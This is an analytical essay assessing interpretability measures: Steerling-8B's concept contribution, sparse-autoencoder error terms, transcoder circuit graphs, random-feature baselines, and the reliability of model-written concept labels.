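Suppose a model's next word can only be "court" or "judge". Labelled concepts contribute 10 to both logits, discovered concepts contribute nothing, and the remainder contributes 2 to "court" and nothing to "judge". The logits are then 12 and 10, which gives "court" a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. Concepts contribute 10/12, or 83%, of the logit for "court", but without the remainder the two words would be equally likely.

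One way to avoid this problem is to apply the formula to the difference between two logits, replacing *W_y* with *W_y* − *W_y′*, where *y′* is the runner-up. In this example, the labelled concepts contribute 0 to the difference and the remainder contributes 2, so the concept contribution is 0%.

Topic concepts are likely to behave somewhat like this. "Legal text" should make "court", "judge" and "contract" all more likely, which narrows the choice to legal words without selecting one. The labelled concepts then explain much of why the model chose "court" over "banana", but nothing about why it chose "court" over "judge". Many of Steerling-8B's labelled concepts are topics whose labels apply to whole passages, so they may be better at explaining why a passage is about law than why it contains a particular word.

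The concept contribution can also understate the concepts' influence. If the remainder added a similar amount to every logit, it would lower the concept contribution without affecting the choice of token. The size and direction of the error in Steerling-8B are therefore unknown.

### What moves the number

Before training Steerling-8B, Guide Labs compared design choices in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They changed one setting at a time and tracked the concept contribution and language performance, including accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a short passage.

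| Change from the standard design | Concept contribution | Language performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.80 | HellaSwag about 0.36 |
| Separate vector for every discovered concept | about 0.90 | No visible change |
| No remainder | 1.0 by construction | HellaSwag about 0.31, clearly higher validation loss |
| Five discovered concepts per labelled one instead of three | No visible change | Much the same |
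| Teacher forcing for discovered concepts falls to zero | Slightly higher | Slightly worse |

Guide Labs raised the concept contribution by about ten points by giving each discovered concept its own vector, a design they call a dense head. The standard design, which Steerling-8B uses, builds these vectors from 256 shared ones. Guide Labs explain that this compression forces the model to rely more on the remainder, but they chose it to save parameters because it did not visibly reduce language performance.

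The dense head cut the remainder's share from about 20% to 10% because the discovered concepts became better at reproducing what the labelled ones missed. This didn't make the model easier for a person to understand, since the list of labelled concepts and the rating of how well their vectors matched their names stayed the same.

The concept contribution would be 100% even if discovered concepts reproduced the whole hidden state and the labelled ones contributed nothing. A high figure therefore means that the concept module can rebuild the part of *h* that affects the output, but not that anyone can interpret the concepts it uses.

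Removing the remainder automatically raises the figure to 1.0, because ℓ_ε is then zero for every token. Guide Labs acknowledge that this doesn't mean the decomposition is better. Removing the remainder also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 36% to 31%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its above-chance accuracy. Guide Labs kept the remainder because they didn't know how this loss would change in a larger model.

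The model without a remainder still used the compressed discovered concepts, though, which could not represent everything the labelled ones missed. A dense head might have reduced the loss in accuracy. A model with a dense head and no remainder would be worth testing because it would have no part outside the concepts, even if most of them still needed names.

### Deleting the remainder from the finished model

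Guide Labs also deleted the remainder from Steerling-8B after training, and describes the effect on several benchmarks as small. It takes this to mean that most of the information the model uses to make predictions is in the concepts.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment on the smaller model, which was trained without a remainder. Such a model has to learn language while everything it passes to the output head goes through the concept module, which is unreliable early in training. Steerling-8B had the remainder during training, and dropout repeatedly removed parts of it, so the model was also trained to work without them. The remainder may be more important for training a good model than for running one. The two effects can't be compared directly, because the models also differ greatly in size and in the amount of text they were trained on.

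The deletion test avoids some weaknesses of the 84% figure in the same post. If the remainder often decided between tokens, as in the "court" and "judge" example, deleting it should change many answers. Cancellation between the labelled and discovered parts doesn't affect the test, because it uses their sum. A small effect on benchmarks is therefore better evidence than the 84% figure that the concepts are enough for these tasks.

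But most standard benchmarks ask the model to choose between a few fixed answers, which is much easier than choosing the next token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Accuracy can also stay the same if deletion corrects as many answers as it spoils. The rise in validation loss would be a more sensitive measure, because it would reflect every change in the probability of the correct token. The claim also covers only "several" benchmarks, so we don't know what happened on the others.

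Deleting the remainder leaves the discovered concepts in place, so the test doesn't measure how well the labelled concepts would do on their own. That would require deleting both *û* and *ε* and running the model on *k̂* alone, a test Guide Labs do not appear to have published. Accuracy would probably fall a great deal, since the labelled concepts mostly describe whole passages and the model has to predict individual words.

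### Does a high share mean that edits work?

In the release post, Guide Labs argue that the high share matters for control. If predictions depend on the concepts, editing a concept should change what the model does. With a low share, an edit might have little effect because most of the computation takes place outside the concepts.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested edits to Steerling-8B on a medical task. The model had to identify patients who needed urgent care from descriptions of them. It identified 47 of 132 urgent cases written by a physician and missed the other 85. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between identified and missed cases of the same type, and set those activations to various values.

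Zero was the most successful of these settings. It corrected 17 of the 85 missed cases but made 25 of the 47 correct ones wrong. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and made 29 wrong. The difference between the chosen and random concepts was not statistically significant, so the experiment provides no evidence that choosing relevant concepts helped.

However, setting random concepts to zero changed the answers in 55 of 132 cases, which is odd. At most 32 labelled concepts are active at any token, so if Basu and colleagues drew their random concepts from the whole list, nearly all would already have been inactive, and setting them to zero should have done almost nothing.

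A likely explanation is that the model generated its answers with random sampling, so even a tiny change to the probabilities could lead to a different text. Basu and colleagues report using deterministic generation for two of their experiments on another model, but not for this one. They searched each answer for words associated with emergencies, so a change in wording would be counted as a change in diagnosis.

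Much of the apparent effect of the edits may therefore be noise. Selecting concepts was also difficult, because the 132 cases were spread over as many as 18 medical categories, which left only a handful of examples for choosing 20 concepts. The experiment is a reason to doubt that someone can correct Steerling-8B's medical errors by picking concepts this way, but it shows little about how much of the output the concepts control.

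Morishige's test produced a clearer effect. Given the opening "When renting an apartment, the most important thing to consider is", the unedited model wrote about location, schools and transport. When the concept for legal relations between tenants and landlords was raised to 2.0, the model wrote about unpaid rent and eviction. At −1.0 it went back to types of property and their location, and at 3.0 or more it repeated the same tokens. This is a single example, but the random seed was the same each time and the change matched the concept's name.

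An edit like this can have a strong effect even if the concept contributes little to what the model normally writes, because it adds a large amount of the concept's vector to text in which the concept might otherwise have been inactive. Successful steering shows that the output head responds to a concept, while the concept contribution measures how much concepts added to the model's ordinary predictions.

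### Does the share grow with scale?

Guide Labs argue that the share rises as models get larger and train for longer. They trained a series of smaller models with four different compute budgets, where compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and fitted this curve to the results:

share = *e* − *A* · *C*^(−β)

*C* is the compute, *A* and β determine how quickly the share rises, and *e* is the limit it approaches with unlimited compute. For models that generate text in the same way as Steerling-8B, the best fit had *e* = 1.0 and β = 0.141. With these values, the remainder would shrink towards zero as compute grows, but halving its share would take about 140 times as much compute.

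Extrapolating the curve to the compute used for Steerling-8B gives a predicted concept contribution of 91.9%, but the measured value was 87.6%. Guide Labs count this as a good prediction because the error is less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That seems generous, since the small models' values only ranged from roughly 0.65 to 0.85. The prediction was also less accurate for the remainder, which was 12.4% of the total instead of the predicted 8.1%, or about one and a half times as large.

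At the largest budget used for the fit, the curve gives a share of about 82%. Predicting no further increase would have been nearly as accurate for Steerling-8B as using the curve, since that prediction would have been about five points too low and the curve was about four points too high. The share did rise with scale, but only by a little over half as much as the curve predicted.

We can't determine from the small models where the rise will stop, either. The 90% confidence interval for *e* runs from 0.856 to 1.0, the highest value possible. Steerling-8B's share is already slightly above the bottom of this range, so it could have almost stopped rising or could keep approaching 100%. Guide Labs warns that the small models' results don't curve enough to identify the limit, and that the fitted values are better read as bounds than as precise predictions.

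Guide Labs also fitted a curve to a second set of small models, which generate text strictly from left to right, as most language models do. The estimated limit was 93.7%, with an interval from 89.0% to 100%. The curve predicted a share of 91.5% for a model trained with as much compute as Steerling-8B, but Guide Labs has not trained a large model of this kind to check the prediction.

Two differences in design might explain why Steerling-8B fell short:

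- Until mid-training, Steerling-8B had less dropout on the remainder than the small models, and so less pressure to move information into the concepts.
- All the models built their discovered concepts from 256 shared vectors, whatever the size of their hidden state. These vectors can cover up to 80% of the dimensions in the smallest model, whose hidden state has 320 entries, but only about 6% in Steerling-8B, which has 4,096.

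The compression seems the more interesting possibility, because removing it raised the share by ten points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If compression is responsible, a larger set of shared vectors would raise the share for Steerling-8B. The increase would again come from discovered concepts, so human labels would not explain any more of the model.

Compute alone also explains only about half of the variation in concept contribution between the small models (R² = 0.52). Two models with the same compute can have quite different shares, because one may have more parameters and the other more training text. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post from August, fits the two separately:

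share = *e* − (*A_P* · *P*^(−α) + *A_D* · *D*^(−β))

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The new formula raised R² from 0.49–0.75 to 0.62–0.94 across all four of Guide Labs' interpretability measures and both kinds of model. Some improvement is expected because the new formula has five adjustable numbers instead of three. The size of the improvement suggests that how a developer divides compute between parameters and training tokens matters, but Steerling-8B is still the only large model available for checking either formula.

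## Share of internal activity reconstructed by sparse autoencoders

An ordinary language model has no concept layer, but researchers can fit something similar after training, usually a sparse autoencoder. This second network rebuilds each hidden state from a few learned directions. The results are a useful comparison for Steerling-8B because they show how much of an unmodified model's internal state researchers have rebuilt from parts that a person might be able to name.

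### Features and the error term

A sparse autoencoder reads the hidden states at one layer of a finished model, whose weights stay fixed. For each hidden state *h*, an encoder scores every feature and keeps only the *k* highest scores, setting the rest to zero:

*z* = TopK(*W* (*h* − *b*))

Each feature *j* also has a direction *d_j* with as many entries as *h*. A decoder multiplies each direction by its score and adds up the results:

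*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *z_j* *d_j*

Training adjusts *W*, *b* and the directions to minimise the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied this version to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Older versions use a penalty on large scores instead of a fixed *k*, which also shrinks the scores of features that should be active.

The error term, *e* = *h* − *ĥ*, is the part of *h* that the features don't reconstruct. The features and the error term always add up exactly to *h*, however bad the features are, just as Steerling-8B's three parts do.

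Sparse autoencoders usually have many more features than the hidden state has entries, because researchers expect a model to represent far more properties than there are entries by giving the properties overlapping directions and using only a few at a time. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 16 million features. Nobody chooses the features in advance or labels them, so they resemble Steerling-8B's discovered concepts, which Guide Labs train with a similar squared error.

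### Variance explained and loss recovered

The most common measure of an autoencoder is variance explained, the share of the variation in hidden states across tokens that its reconstruction *ĥ* captures. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and outputting the average hidden state for every token scores 0.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions instead. Researchers run the model with *ĥ* in place of *h* and record its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. They compare this with the normal loss and with the loss when they replace *h* with zeros:

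loss recovered = (*L*_zero − *L_ĥ*) / (*L*_zero − *L_h*)

The two measures can give nearly opposite results. Suppose that the hidden state from the earlier example, (10, 1), varies across tokens, so that the first entry is 10 or −10 and the second is 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. An autoencoder that reconstructs only the first entry explains 99% of the variance. But if the rest of the model uses only the second entry, to choose between two words, its choice is no better than chance, just as it would be with zeros, so the loss recovered is 0%. An autoencoder that reconstructs only the second entry explains 1% of the variance and recovers 100% of the loss.

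*ReSAE* (2026) reports a milder mismatch between variance explained and text prediction in Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. Before training the autoencoders, it removes the part of the hidden states that a linear rule can predict. Compared with standard autoencoders, these explain less variance, but the model predicts text better when they replace several layers at once.

Loss recovered can also make an autoencoder look too good, because it uses a baseline that replaces the hidden state with zeros, which greatly increases the model's loss. Suppose the loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 with zeros. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.18 then scores 98.2%. But language models improve slowly as developers add compute, so lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2 could take much more compute.

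Gao and colleagues' autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but they preferred to measure its quality by the compute needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. With the autoencoder's reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The missing 1.8% is therefore important, though the 10% figure doesn't mean that the features explain 10% of GPT-4.

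### Remainders that more features may not remove

The obvious response to a large error term is to train a larger autoencoder. Gao and colleagues found that this helps, but that their results fit a curve much better if the error levels off above zero. In their formula for GPT-4, the lowest possible unexplained share depends only on the number of active features:

floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

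With 128 active features, this comes to about 18% of the variance, no matter how many features the autoencoder can choose from. The exact figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated to an autoencoder of unlimited size. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the hidden state may have a different kind of structure, or in the extreme case be unstructured noise, which a few features can't capture.

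Researchers often call the internal activity that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained "dark matter". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that they use the term for several different quantities. It cites a finding that autoencoders of three sizes each explained at least 65% of the variance at a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the error term contains in published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open language models. They fitted a linear map that predicts *e* from *h*, which splits the error into a part that the map predicts and a nonlinear remainder. If an autoencoder has not yet learned a feature, the resulting error should be roughly proportional to how far *h* extends in that feature's direction,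 so a linear map should be able to predict much of it.

The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Wider autoencoders had less total error, but at the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed about the same size when the number of active features was held fixed. At other layers it shrank somewhat. If the pattern at the middle layers continues, widening the autoencoders further would reduce only the linear part.

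Engels and colleagues then tested whether the nonlinear part of the error differs from the linear part. They trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder, choosing a case where the two parts were about equally large. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. The difference is fairly small, and leaving 54% unexplained is a poor result, so the linear part evidently contains more than features the first autoencoder failed to learn.

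A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total unexplained share by 3 to 5%, but hardly changed the nonlinear part. When Engels and colleagues restored each part of the error separately, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the part restored. The nonlinear part therefore affects the model's predictions, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete.

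### Error terms in circuit tracing

Explaining how a model reaches an answer requires connecting features across many layers, and errors at each layer can add up. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic attempted such explanations for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but, instead of reconstructing their input, use the model's hidden states to reconstruct the outputs of its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

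In the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%, with 235 active. These figures describe MLP outputs, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares for whole hidden states.

Ameisen and colleagues also replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's reconstruction, which had an error of 11.5%. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The match would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the test left out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

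To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of the activity that the reconstruction misses at every layer, so that the altered model gives exactly the original output for that prompt. They then draw a graph of how the model's features influence one another. The added parts appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect later features but are themselves unexplained.

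In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started at error nodes. When each layer had its own transcoder, which couldn't write to later layers, the traceable share fell to 37%.

The share can be much lower for unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for password-stealing software, scrambling the request's spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. A high average share is therefore little help to someone investigating an attempt to get around a model's safeguards.

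The graphs also treat attention as given. Attention determines which earlier tokens a model draws information from, so the graphs show what information moved but not why. Some of the computation would remain unexplained even if there were no error nodes.

### When one direction dominates

The (10, 1) example resembles what happens in some real models. Language models often produce a few extremely large values at particular tokens, such as the first token in a text. These values draw attention to those tokens and can be mostly independent of the text's content.

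Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. If *w* is that direction's share of the variance, the total unexplained share *U* is a weighted average:

*U* = *w* *U*_dominant + (1 − *w*) *U*_rest

The autoencoders rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly, so *U*_dominant is close to zero and

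*U*_rest ≈ *U* / (1 − *w*)

Delisle and Tan's standard autoencoders, with 64 active features, left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. In GPT-2, the dominant direction has 97% of the variance and the autoencoder explains 99.6% of the total, so the unexplained 0.4% is about 13% of the remaining 3%. The unexplained share was largest in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

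These autoencoders were small, with four features for every entry in the hidden state, so larger ones might do better. Some published autoencoders rescale hidden states before training, which greatly reduces the problem. But in Gemma Scope 2, a published collection of autoencoders, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is still about twice the overall figure.

Delisle and Tan address this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the unexplained share of the remaining activity by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, to roughly 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Most of the unexplained activity therefore has some cause other than the dominant direction.

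The dominant direction also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another autoencoder trained on the same data from a different random start. Each autoencoder built the same large direction from a different combination of features, and deleting one feature upset the balance between them.

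In the affected models, training without the dominant direction raised the match rate among the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5%. But across all features, only 44% to 68% had a match. Two autoencoders can therefore explain the same share of the variance with substantially different features.

### Random features

An autoencoder may reconstruct hidden states well without finding the properties the model represents, if many different lists of features can rebuild the same states. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial hidden states whose components they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each hidden state by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time.

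When all the true directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

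Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights stayed at their random starting values. The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
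| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The first row is for a different kind of autoencoder from the other two, and the number of active features also varies between rows.)

Guessing scores 0.5 at detecting a concept. The researchers pick the best of more than 70,000 features, so some random features will match a concept such as "positive review" by luck. The random versions of the autoencoders did clearly worse at changing facts and much worse at explaining variance, leaving about 40% unexplained instead of 15%.

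A third baseline, which Korznikov and colleagues call "soft-frozen", came closest in the paper to matching the fully trained autoencoder. It explained 0.79 of the variance, nearly as much as the trained version. A language model's descriptions of the baseline's features predicted which texts would activate them almost as well as descriptions of the trained version's features did (0.88 against 0.90).

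However, soft-frozen features are still partly learned. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so training can determine up to 36% of its squared length. With tens of thousands of features, that leaves plenty of room to learn. These results show that an autoencoder can do well without moving its features far from where they started, but they don't show that random features do equally well.

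*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a trained sparse autoencoder with a random-decoder baseline on vectors that summarise satellite observations. With 16 active features, the trained autoencoder left 2.7% of the variance unexplained and the baseline left 22%. This supports the view that learning the decoder's directions matters for reconstruction, although these vectors don't come from a language model.

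Variance explained therefore distinguishes learned features from random ones, but the artificial data show that it doesn't separate the right features from other learned features that also fit the data. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

### Reconstructed and named shares

Unlike labelled concepts, a sparse autoencoder's features get names only after training, when a person or another language model examines the texts that activate them. Some features may never get names, so the share of internal activity that the autoencoder reconstructs is an upper limit on the share that its named features can explain.

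Suppose an autoencoder explains 80% of the variance, but only 50% when limited to the features someone can name. The named share is then at most 50%, and less if some names are wrong. Like the 80% figure, Steerling-8B's concept contribution includes unnamed units, but the two aren't directly comparable because the concept contribution measures a share of the output score.

Researchers can avoid naming features afterwards by starting from directions that already have words attached. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this for several Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden state affects the model's final hidden states at the current and later tokens, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. Multiplying the result by the output weights gives one direction for each token in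 the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along the "lemon" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "lemon" at some point.

They then rebuilt each hidden state from a small number of these directions, typically about 25 in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions. Few sparse autoencoder features aligned with the directions used in the reconstruction, and the rest were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping.

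Of these figures, this 10% comes closest to measuring the share explained by named concepts, but it isn't an upper limit on what people could name. The method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it would miss many that need a phrase. Subtracting the score of random directions also makes the measure stricter than ordinary variance explained.

A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues recorded hidden states for prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average over other topics. Only 6–7% of the variance in the resulting vectors lay along the word directions. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and edited its hidden states to replace its choice with another. When the edit used only the part along the word directions, the new choice was among the model's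 five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when it used the rest, scaled to the same size.

Removing the most active word directions across many layers brought accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions close to zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. A list of concepts that covers a small part of the hidden state could therefore be very informative about some tasks and nearly useless for others.

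## Whether the concept names are accurate

A named unit makes a model easier to understand only if the name describes what the unit encodes. Suppose named units supply 80% of an output score, but a quarter of that share comes from units with wrong names. Then the names correctly describe only 60% of the score, and someone who trusts all of them will misread the 20% that comes from the misnamed units.

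Even if the labels are right, a unit can learn more than its name describes, as happens with leakage. Guide Labs give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. The unit's contribution to the output could be calculated exactly, but its name would still be incomplete. The labels can also be wrong, either because a name describes its texts badly or because it is applied to the wrong texts.

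### How models wrote and applied the labels

Koh and colleagues could start from bird attributes that people had already labelled. No comparable list existed for the range of text that language models learn from, so Guide Labs built one with a three-stage system called Atlas.

In the first stage, a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct ("Mistral"), read 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents and wrote about 10 to 15 short tags for each passage. A passage about finding rare Pokémon got tags such as "gaming", "how-to" and "random-generation". Guide Labs chose Mistral largely because it followed the required format, since a 1% failure rate would have spoiled nearly half a million annotations.

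The second stage turned about 14 million different tags into a library of concepts. Atlas grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters, so "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together. Mistral rated the coherence of each cluster, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000. For each remaining cluster, Mistral generated a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description from 50 to 100 of the tags. Atlas then merged near-duplicates over several rounds, and a language model wrote a new name for each merged group. Merging can make names broader. In Guide Labs' illustration, "Machine Learning Foundations" and "Applied Machine Learning" become "Machine Learning Methods & Applications".

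This produced about 33,606 concepts. Guide Labs added roughly 126 more from fixed lists, mostly for tone and references to demographic groups, for a total of 33,732.

In the third stage, Guide Labs trained a much smaller model, the annotator, to apply the names. The annotator learned from 2.3 million passages whose concepts came from Mistral's tags, then labelled the roughly 11 billion passages in the training corpus. Models therefore wrote and applied nearly all of the "human-readable" labels, and people checked only small samples.

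Guide Labs had Mistral rate the output of each stage from 1 to 5, according to how strongly a tag or concept was present in its passage:

| What Mistral rated | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 |
| Concepts inherited from tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 |
| Concepts applied by the annotator | 4.93 million | 2.94 |

The last row matters most, because Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's labels. A score of 3 means the concept is moderately present. Guide Labs count scores of 2 or higher as successes, but the judge's instructions define 2 as a weak or tangential connection. Part of the drop in the last row may be because Guide Labs selected the test passages to include more rare concepts.

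Mistral rated its own work in the first row and largely its own work in the second. This could have inflated the scores, but people rated matching samples about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did. These samples contained only 50 passages each, and Guide Labs report no human ratings for the annotator's labels. The ratings also cover only the labels that Atlas applied, so they don't show how many concepts it missed.

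### Model labels compared with expert labels

Image datasets that already have expert labels allow a more direct test. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues compared concept-bottleneck models trained on expert labels with ones trained on labels from vision-language models. They concluded that vision-language models can't yet replace high-quality expert annotation. Training on the vision-language models' labels led to less accurate concepts and, depending on the dataset, to more leakage and more units that mixed several concepts.

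*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) found a large gap on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. LF-CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM rely on vision-language models for their concepts.

| Model | Concept F1 | Task F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, all true labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, 0.71% of true labels | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| LF-CBM | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.76 |
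| VLG-CBM | 0.54 | 0.49 |

LF-CBM did the task nearly as well as the fully labelled model, even though its concepts were far less accurate. Good task performance is therefore weak evidence that the concept names are accurate. The model with less than 1% of the true labels had much better concepts than any of the three methods without them, which suggests that a little careful labelling can improve concepts a lot. Debole and colleagues also suggest seeking manual labels for the concepts that models annotate badly.

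These results apply only loosely to Atlas. Mistral labels text, which is probably easier than recognising details in a picture. But Guide Labs don't appear to have compared Atlas with expert labels, so the size of any gap is unknown.

### What people made of the names

A language model can write a fluent name for a cluster of texts that have nothing meaningful in common, and another model may then approve the name. To check for this, Guide Labs asked people to name concepts without seeing the existing names.

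The people saw a list of words that are unusually common in passages with the concept. The measure for choosing these words is called lift:

lift(*w*, *c*) = *P*(*w* | *c*) / *P*(*w*)

If "court" makes up 0.5% of the words in passages labelled "legal text" and 0.01% of words overall, its lift is 50.

In the first phase, nine people gave 303 responses on 100 concepts spread evenly over ten subject areas. Each response included a name for the concept and a rating from 1 to 5 for how clearly the listed words formed a recognisable concept. Of the responses, 55% had a rating of 4 or 5, 27% were borderline, and 17% had ratings of incoherent or noisy. People all agreed on whether the list was coherent for only 53% of the concepts.

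In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. They gave 1,025 ratings:

| Source of the name | Average fit, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person in the first phase | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 |

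The raters clearly rejected some plausible phrases. Atlas's names also outscored the human names by more on coherent word lists (about 0.5 points) than on incoherent ones (0.2 points). We would expect this if Atlas's names described something real instead of just sounding good.

It is unclear whether the comparison favoured Atlas. Mistral's input was 50 to 100 tags for each cluster, which may have indicated the topic better than the word lists the people used. But the raters judged the names against those word lists, which Mistral did not have. The comparison is still good evidence that Atlas can name a group of texts about as well as a person working from a word list.

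The sample covers only about 0.1% of the library, though. Guide Labs don't appear to explain how they chose the 34 concepts for the second phase. If they favoured concepts with clear word lists, the average for the whole library would be lower. Guide Labs also note that some concepts need expert knowledge that the raters may not have had.

A larger limitation is that the study doesn't involve Steerling-8B. The word lists came from labelled passages, so Guide Labs could have run the study before training the model. It tests whether "legal text" is a good name for the passages with that label, not whether the model's "legal text" unit encodes legal text.

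### Detecting concepts in text

One test of the units is whether they activate on the right passages. The usual measure is AUC, which here is the probability that a random passage with a concept scores higher for that concept than a random passage without it. Guide Labs reported an AUC of 96.2% for Steerling-8B's labelled concepts.

This score is high but can still allow many errors, because most concepts are rare. On Atlas's test passages, the annotator applied about eight of the 33,732 labels to each passage, so an average concept appears in roughly 245 of every million passages. With an AUC of 96.2%, on average 3.8% of the passages without the concept, or about 38,000 per million, score higher than a random passage with it. The highest-scoring passages might still be mostly correct if a few passages that contain the concept but score very low account for most of this average. The share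 of passages above a given score that contain the concept would be more informative.

The technical report by Guide Labs gives the concept loss instead, which was 0.002 both before and after mid-training. This looks tiny, but so would the loss of a model that ignored the text. If we assume that the loss is an average over concepts and that passages have about eight labels each, the probability of a random concept being present is *p* = 0.000245. A model that always gave this probability would have an average loss of

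−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.0023

The reported figure has only one significant digit, so it can't show how much better than this Steerling-8B is.

The test labels for concept loss came from Atlas, and those for AUC probably did too. If Atlas wrongly labelled insurance adverts as "legal text", a unit that made the same mistake would score well. These checks therefore measure how well the model has learned Atlas's labels, but they don't test whether those labels are correct.

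They also work on whole passages, so they can't show whether a unit activates on the right words. Guide Labs could test this with the individually labelled tokens from steering training.

### Names and the tokens they promote

A second way to test a unit is to look at its effect on the output. Multiplying a concept's vector by the output weights shows which tokens the concept makes more likely. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, Guide Labs show tokens such as "ISBN", "Publisher", "Press" and "Penguin". These fit the name well, although the list also includes "engage".

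Guide Labs call the match between a concept's name and its top tokens "known concept alignment". Mistral rates this match from 1 to 5, given the name, description and tokens. Steerling-8B averaged 3.73 on a random sample of concepts after pretraining and 3.77 after mid-training. A 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept but many are off-topic, and a 4 means that they mostly represent it.

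An average of 3.77 doesn't show how many individual names are reliable. Nearly every concept might match its name fairly well, or 69% might match perfectly and 31% not at all. Guide Labs also doesn't appear to report a score for deliberately wrong names. That baseline would make 3.77 easier to interpret, because similar but wrong names scored 2.72 in the human study, well above the bottom of the scale.

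The description of this measure calls the names "human-assigned", but Mistral or another language model wrote nearly all of them. Mistral wrote the tags, named the clusters and judged whether the units matched the names. Guide Labs argue that the human study justifies using a model as the judge, because people could recognise concepts from words and approved of Atlas's names. But they don't report whether people and Mistral agree when rating a unit's top tokens. Testing this on a few hundred concepts would be easy and seems the most useful check to add.

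Concept names can also match tokens poorly without making the model worse at language. In Guide Labs' teacher-forcing test, alignment reached only about 2.6 instead of 3.7 when the model's own predictions completely replaced the true labels during pretraining, but language performance was about the same.

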